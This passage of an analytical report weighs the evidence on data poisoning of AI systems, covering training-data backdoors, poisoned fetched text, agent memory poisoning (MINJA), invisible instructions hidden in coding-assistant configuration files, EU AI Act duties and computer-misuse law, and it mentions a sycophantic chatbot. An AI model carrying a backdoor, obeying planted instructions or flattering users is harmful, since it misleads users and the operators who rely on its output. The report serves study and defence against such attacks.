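| Channel | Laboratory attacks | Tests on live products | Attempts by outsiders | Confirmed effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour logged in use | Yes | A handcart of phones on Google Maps | False "not spam" reports at Gmail; fan campaigns | Altered music charts and trending lists |
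| Ratings of a chatbot's answers | Yes | – | – | A sycophantic model, but without a known attacker |
| Published text and pictures used in training | Yes | – | Protest groups; treated artwork; pro-Russian news sites | – |
| Text fetched at answer time | Yes | The hot-dog ranking | Jokes, planted news and promotional pages | False reports of deaths in AI answers |
| Notes in an assistant's memory | Yes | A made-up website saved as a trusted source | Prompts from 31 companies | – |

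The best-documented effects involve fetched text and running counts, and neither requires changing a model's weights. Most of these effects are on what a system outputs. DuckDuckGo's users could read that a living president had died, but nobody has documented an injury or a financial loss from that answer.

Nobody appears to have publicly confirmed that outsiders changed the weights of a major deployed language model by poisoning its data. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, from a US intelligence research programme, concluded in January 2026 that most publicly disclosed cases were academic demonstrations or fairly simple attempts. The programme's researchers ran their backdoor detectors on models from public repositories and found no coordinated attack on widely deployed systems. This finding offers limited reassurance, because the report also describes traditional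 detection methods as obsolete for large language models.

Hershkovitz presents four "real-world" cases, but two of them are research demonstrations. One is the work by Carlini and colleagues on expired domains and Wikipedia snapshots. The other is a 2018 experiment on models that predict doses of warfarin, a blood thinner that can cause fatal bleeding at the wrong dose. By Hershkovitz's account, the poison changed the predicted doses for 75% of patients by an average of 93%. The researchers used a patient dataset, and no patient received a dose from the poisoned model.

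The third case is Tay, whose weights may never have changed. The fourth is the Pravda network, more than 180 pro-Kremlin websites that pose as news outlets. Investigators found over 1,900 links to these sites in 44 language editions of Wikipedia. Hershkovitz concludes that the operation "successfully poisons AI training data", citing these links and chatbots' failure to warn users about the network's content.

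The links show that crawlers could reach the text. About four-fifths of them were in the Russian and Ukrainian editions, which leaves roughly 400 for the other 42 editions. ExecutiveGov's *Securing Defense AI Against Data Manipulation* reports that, according to the Atlantic Council's research lab, chatbots cite the network's domains. But a citation suggests that the chatbot fetched the page while answering. To show an effect on training, investigators would need to question a model with search turned off and compare its answers with those of a version trained before the campaign.

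### Why few incidents come to light

The effects of poisoning look like ordinary mistakes. Suppose a chatbot answers a million medical questions a month and gets 3% of them wrong. If poisoning causes one more wrong answer in every 10,000, the monthly total rises from 30,000 to 30,100, and no one is likely to notice. Some triggers also arise without an attacker. The TrojAI report describes "natural" Trojans, which are shortcuts that models learn from unpoisoned data, such as associating cows with grassy backgrounds. Attackers can exploit these in the same way as planted triggers.

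Outsiders rarely have the information to investigate, because developers seldom publish their training data or their rules for choosing which ratings to use. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, even policymakers have limited access to information about how developers test and monitor their systems, and limited sharing among companies makes it harder to tell which risks matter most. A user who receives a false answer usually can't tell whether it came from the model's weights or from a web page. The OECD incident monitor's entry on the false report of Trump's death seems to mix up the two.

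There is no general duty to report poisoning. The European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI covers serious-incident reporting by developers of the most advanced models, and California's SB 53 also has rules on incident reporting. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says it is too early to judge the effect of such rules. A recommender that slightly favours one seller would probably not count as a serious incident, and a backdoor that nobody triggers causes no incident to report.

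A simple calculation shows how much an empty record can hide. If there have been $N$ successful attacks and each has an independent probability $d$ of becoming public, the chance of seeing no reports at all is about

$$e^{-Nd}$$

This stays above 5% as long as $N$ is less than about $3/d$. If half of all successful attacks become public, an empty record makes more than six attacks unlikely. If only one in a hundred does, an empty record is compatible with up to 300. The fraction $d$ is probably much higher for fetched text, where answers often link to their sources, than for a backdoor in the weights. Some of the difference between channels in the table may therefore reflect how visible attacks are.

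Incident databases can't correct for this. The AI Incident Database relies on submissions from journalists, users and researchers, so it mainly records failures that people notice. It also covers harms such as discrimination and misinformation. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025), a study of AI vendors' rules for reporting flaws, linked 320 of the database's incidents to 47 vendors, but that figure is not a count of attacks, let alone of poisoning attacks.

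Other entries are hard to evaluate. The OECD's *AI Data Poisoning Threatens National Security and Public Safety in China* (2026) describes a covert trade in which people plant false data and backdoors in large models. The AI-generated summary names no affected model and gives no measurements, and the OECD warns readers not to treat the monitor's contents as its official view. The entry is worth tracing to the original reporting, but it is not enough to confirm a case.

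### What practitioners reported

Surveys can reach companies that never publicise their incidents, but the available ones predate most of today's chatbots and agents. *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022) surveyed about 140 practitioners on which attacks they had seen. Two (1.4%) described poisoning, three (2.1%) described attempts to evade a trained model, and six (4.3%) described data breaches.

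Two cases are too few for a reliable rate. Even if the respondents had been a random sample of the industry, the true share could plausibly have been from 0.2% to 5%. The answers also show how hard it is to identify an attack. One participant recalled "something kind of like a poisoning attack", in which a very common family of malware had distorted a model's training data, but the cause was a badly configured filter. Another had seen poisoning during a penetration test, in which a company pays specialists to attack its own systems.

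A larger survey of 271 practitioners, *Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023), compared researchers' assumptions with how companies used AI. All six attack types it studied, including poisoning and backdoors, were applicable to some systems in practice. But research papers often assume the attacker controls a large share of the training data, and nobody knew what fraction of companies let outsiders access theirs. The survey therefore supports the view that the threat is possible but provides little evidence of how common it is.

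Both surveys are now out of date. In 2022, a company might have trained a small classifier on its own records, and its staff could have known where the data came from. Today, a company that adapts someone else's language model may have no employee who has seen the original training data. If its staff honestly reported that they knew of no poisoning, that would be very weak evidence that none had occurred.

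### The case for urgency

Hershkovitz argues that poisoning differs from ordinary propaganda because it can affect people who never see the original material. A government analyst might reject an article from a fake news site but accept the same claim in a summary by a trusted AI system. An attacker could also prepare a backdoor years in advance and trigger it in a crisis. The TrojAI report adds that data are taking over the role of program code in systems such as spam filters, so people who influence the data gain some of the power programmers used to have.

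Wider use of a system raises the potential damage from an attack but doesn't by itself make the attack more likely to succeed. It can make an attack harder, because popular products receive more data from honest users, although that data gives little protection on rare subjects.

Agents strengthen the case that the risk is serious because they can act on a false statement before anyone has read it. The TrojAI report cites an attack called MINJA, which places harmful records in an agent's memory solely through ordinary interaction with the agent. In another, attackers hide instructions in invisible characters inside shared configuration files for AI coding assistants, which may then write insecure code for everyone who uses the files. That code can keep causing damage after the operator has removed the hidden instructions.

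*Distributed Denial of Science* (2026) tested whether three AI systems would use a poisoned dataset in scientific analyses. The systems retrieved the dataset in 84% of runs and presented the poisoned conclusion without any caveat in 50% of all runs. If all those failures followed retrieval, the failure rate among runs that retrieved the dataset was about 59%.

The systems sometimes rejected the data because it wasn't peer-reviewed. More often, a system that seemed resistant hadn't found the dataset, because its search terms were too simple or too complicated. Improving an agent's search could therefore make the agent easier to poison. These results concern data that the systems fetched, so they don't show that an attacker can plant the same conclusions in a model's weights.

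Cheap automation also helps attackers, since language models can write thousands of differently worded posts and scripts can run the accounts that publish them. But operators automate their checks too, so attackers benefit most clearly where they don't need an account, such as on a personal website.

How long the effects of poisoning last is the least certain part of the case for serious risk. ITPro's *The hidden cost of data poisoning in machine learning* warns businesses that malicious inputs can remain in a system indefinitely. The experiments on later training gave mixed results. Attacks have fewer lasting effects when a company often replaces its model and collects new data, unless it keeps reusing the old data.

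Vasilios Mavroudis of the Alan Turing Institute, who helped run the 250-document experiment, told Fortune (2025) that he was worried about what the finding could mean in practice. According to the same article, the researchers cautioned that the gibberish backdoor is unlikely to pose significant risks in frontier models. These positions are compatible because a harmless demonstration can reveal a weakness that a harmful attack might exploit.

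### The case for restraint

Much of the alarm comes from overstating that experiment's result. ExecutiveGov, a trade publication for US government contractors, wrote that 250 documents can plant a backdoor in a language model "of any size", but the largest model tested had 13 billion weights. Even *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, a paper about hidden compromises in agents, objects that the result doesn't prove that 250 documents could teach a frontier model a complex policy for stealing data. The behaviour in the experiment was far simpler, and many frontier models use a different design, mixture of experts, in which only part of the network processes each token.

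This objection is correct, and Hu and colleagues' experiments with a more complex behaviour support it. But their attack worked better on larger models, so tests on small models could either overstate or understate the risk to frontier models.

Filtering is the second reason not to overstate the risk. TechRadar points out that companies clean and review their data long before training, so poisoning a commercial model takes much more than a misleading paragraph on Wikipedia. Anthropic takes a similar view. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that filtering at the scale of general-purpose models is expensive and makes errors. Developers rarely publish how often their filters catch deliberately poisoned data, so outsiders largely have to trust that the filters work.

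Secrecy makes an attacker's work harder, because someone who doesn't know which pages a developer will collect, or how many ratings it will discard, can't calculate how many pages to publish or ratings to submit. But an attacker who can publish easily can produce more than he needs, and secrecy also prevents independent researchers from measuring how well the pipeline resists poisoning.

Finally, criminals have easier methods. Anyone who wants a company's customer records can try a stolen password without waiting for the company to train a model. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) quotes the annual breach reports of the American telecoms company Verizon. The reports covered 22,052 security incidents, including 12,195 confirmed data breaches, in the year to October 2024, and more than 31,000 incidents, including over 22,000 confirmed breaches, in the following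 year.

Ordinary attacks also work against AI companies. The TrojAI report describes model files in public repositories that run malicious code when opened, without needing a hidden trigger. It also recounts an allegation that an intern at ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, sabotaged model training by altering code. Vectra AI says poisoning "is no longer theoretical", citing malware found in May 2026 in a repository that topped the trending list on Hugging Face, a model-sharing site. As described, however, the malware was hosted alongside a model, so the case is better evidence for the sceptics.

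Comparing thousands of recorded data breaches with almost no recorded poisonings exaggerates the difference, because breaches are easier to recognise and many countries require companies to report them. Poisoning also attracts people whom the breach figures hardly cover, such as sellers who want their products recommended more and artists who object to scraping. They have no use for stolen passwords, and they do not need to know how to break into computers to poison a model.

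The *International AI Safety Report 2026* records the same split among researchers. Some expect attackers to give more capable systems hidden objectives that will be hard to detect, while others believe security measures will be enough. The report considers attacks most serious where an AI system is part of a sensitive workflow. For example, an organisation that relies on a compromised system for cyber defence becomes vulnerable to other attacks too. Judging the risk by use is a better guide to spending than a single estimate for all AI, because it lets an operator with modest evidence of attacks still protect the few uses where one success would be disastrous.

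### Official guidance and the EU AI Act

Governments have so far relied mainly on advice. In 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and its domestic and foreign partners published a nonbinding information sheet on AI data security. According to ExecutiveGov, the sheet treats data as a critical part of the AI supply chain that affects every phase of a system's life. That encourages operators to protect the data a system collects after release as carefully as the original training set.

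Other recommendations follow from the weakness of detection. The TrojAI report advises organisations to have a dedicated team or certification body attack their models before critical use, and to combine several safeguards. Hershkovitz wants agencies to assume that some poisoning will succeed and to practise making decisions when an AI system's output is plausible but unreliable. This practice is useful even to someone who doubts that poisoning is a serious risk, because it also prepares staff for ordinary malfunctions.

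Article 15 of the EU's AI Act legally requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Where appropriate, this must include measures to prevent, detect and respond to attempts to manipulate the training data (data poisoning) and to inputs designed to make a model err. High-risk systems that keep learning after release must also limit the risk that their biased outputs feed into further learning.

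These duties don't apply yet. They were due in August 2026, but an amending law that entered into force in July postponed them. According to the National Law Review, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act will leave out many of the systems that users can most easily influence, because it covers only high-risk systems, and spam filters, shop recommenders and general chatbots are not normally classed as high-risk. The words "where appropriate" also leave open how much poisoning a system must withstand. A regulator could reasonably ask for source records and tests, but no current method would let a developer guarantee that a large model contains no backdoor.

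### Is deceptive input computer misuse?

Computer-crime laws deal mainly with people who enter or damage systems without permission. Someone who submits a false rating has permission to use the rating button, and the operator built the system to learn from users' ratings. No leading court decision appears to settle whether the deception makes this a crime, and older cases support both answers.

In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the US Supreme Court held that a police officer who looked up a number plate for money had not exceeded his authorised access under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, because he was entitled to use the database, even though his purpose was improper. By that reasoning, a dishonest purpose alone wouldn't make an ordinary user's access unauthorised.

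Another part of the same act fits poisoning better. It punishes anyone who knowingly transmits information and by doing so intentionally causes damage without authorisation. The act defines damage as any impairment to the integrity or availability of data, a program or a system. A prosecutor could argue that a poisoned model has lost its integrity. The defence could answer that the model works as designed and that the operator authorised every change by training on users' ratings.

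The English case *DPP v Lennon* (2006) favours the prosecutor. A teenager had sent millions of emails to a former employer. The High Court accepted that anyone with an email address normally consents to receiving messages, but held that this consent did not cover messages sent to disrupt the system. A court could likewise decide that the operator of a site that invites ratings consents only to sincere ones. However, 200 false votes leave a chatbot running normally for almost everyone, whereas a flood of email stops a server from working.

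If the law depends on intent, it may treat the wrong people most harshly. Drivers who announce their campaign's plan provide evidence against themselves, while a fraudster with scripted accounts can claim that each click was a sincere opinion. These laws are even harder to apply to published material. An artist who alters pictures on her own website sends nothing to the developer, whose crawler copies them from the site.

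Deceptive input can break other rules. Giving a false name may breach a site's terms of service, which usually leads to a closed account or a civil claim rather than a prosecution. Fake customer reviews can violate consumer-protection law, and a planted falsehood about a person may be defamatory. These laws deal with the lie itself, so a court wouldn't need to establish whether it changed a model's weights.

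It is also unclear who must pay when poisoning harms someone. The attacker is the obvious choice but may be anonymous or unable to pay. The product's operator might blame the company that trained the model, which might blame a dataset's maintainer. To win a case against any of them, a victim would normally have to show where the poison entered, but the records needed to show this belong to the companies.

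The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products placed on the market from 9 December 2026, makes such claims somewhat easier. It treats software as a product and takes account of a product's ability to keep learning after release. If a defective product injures someone, the manufacturer can't reduce its liability to the victim by pointing to a third party who contributed to the harm. Courts will still have to decide whether a model that learned from poisoned data was defective, or whether its developer had taken all the precautions the public was entitled to expect. The directive covers injuries, damaged property and lost data, but not lost sales, so a restaurant that loses customers to an invented rival would have to rely on other law.
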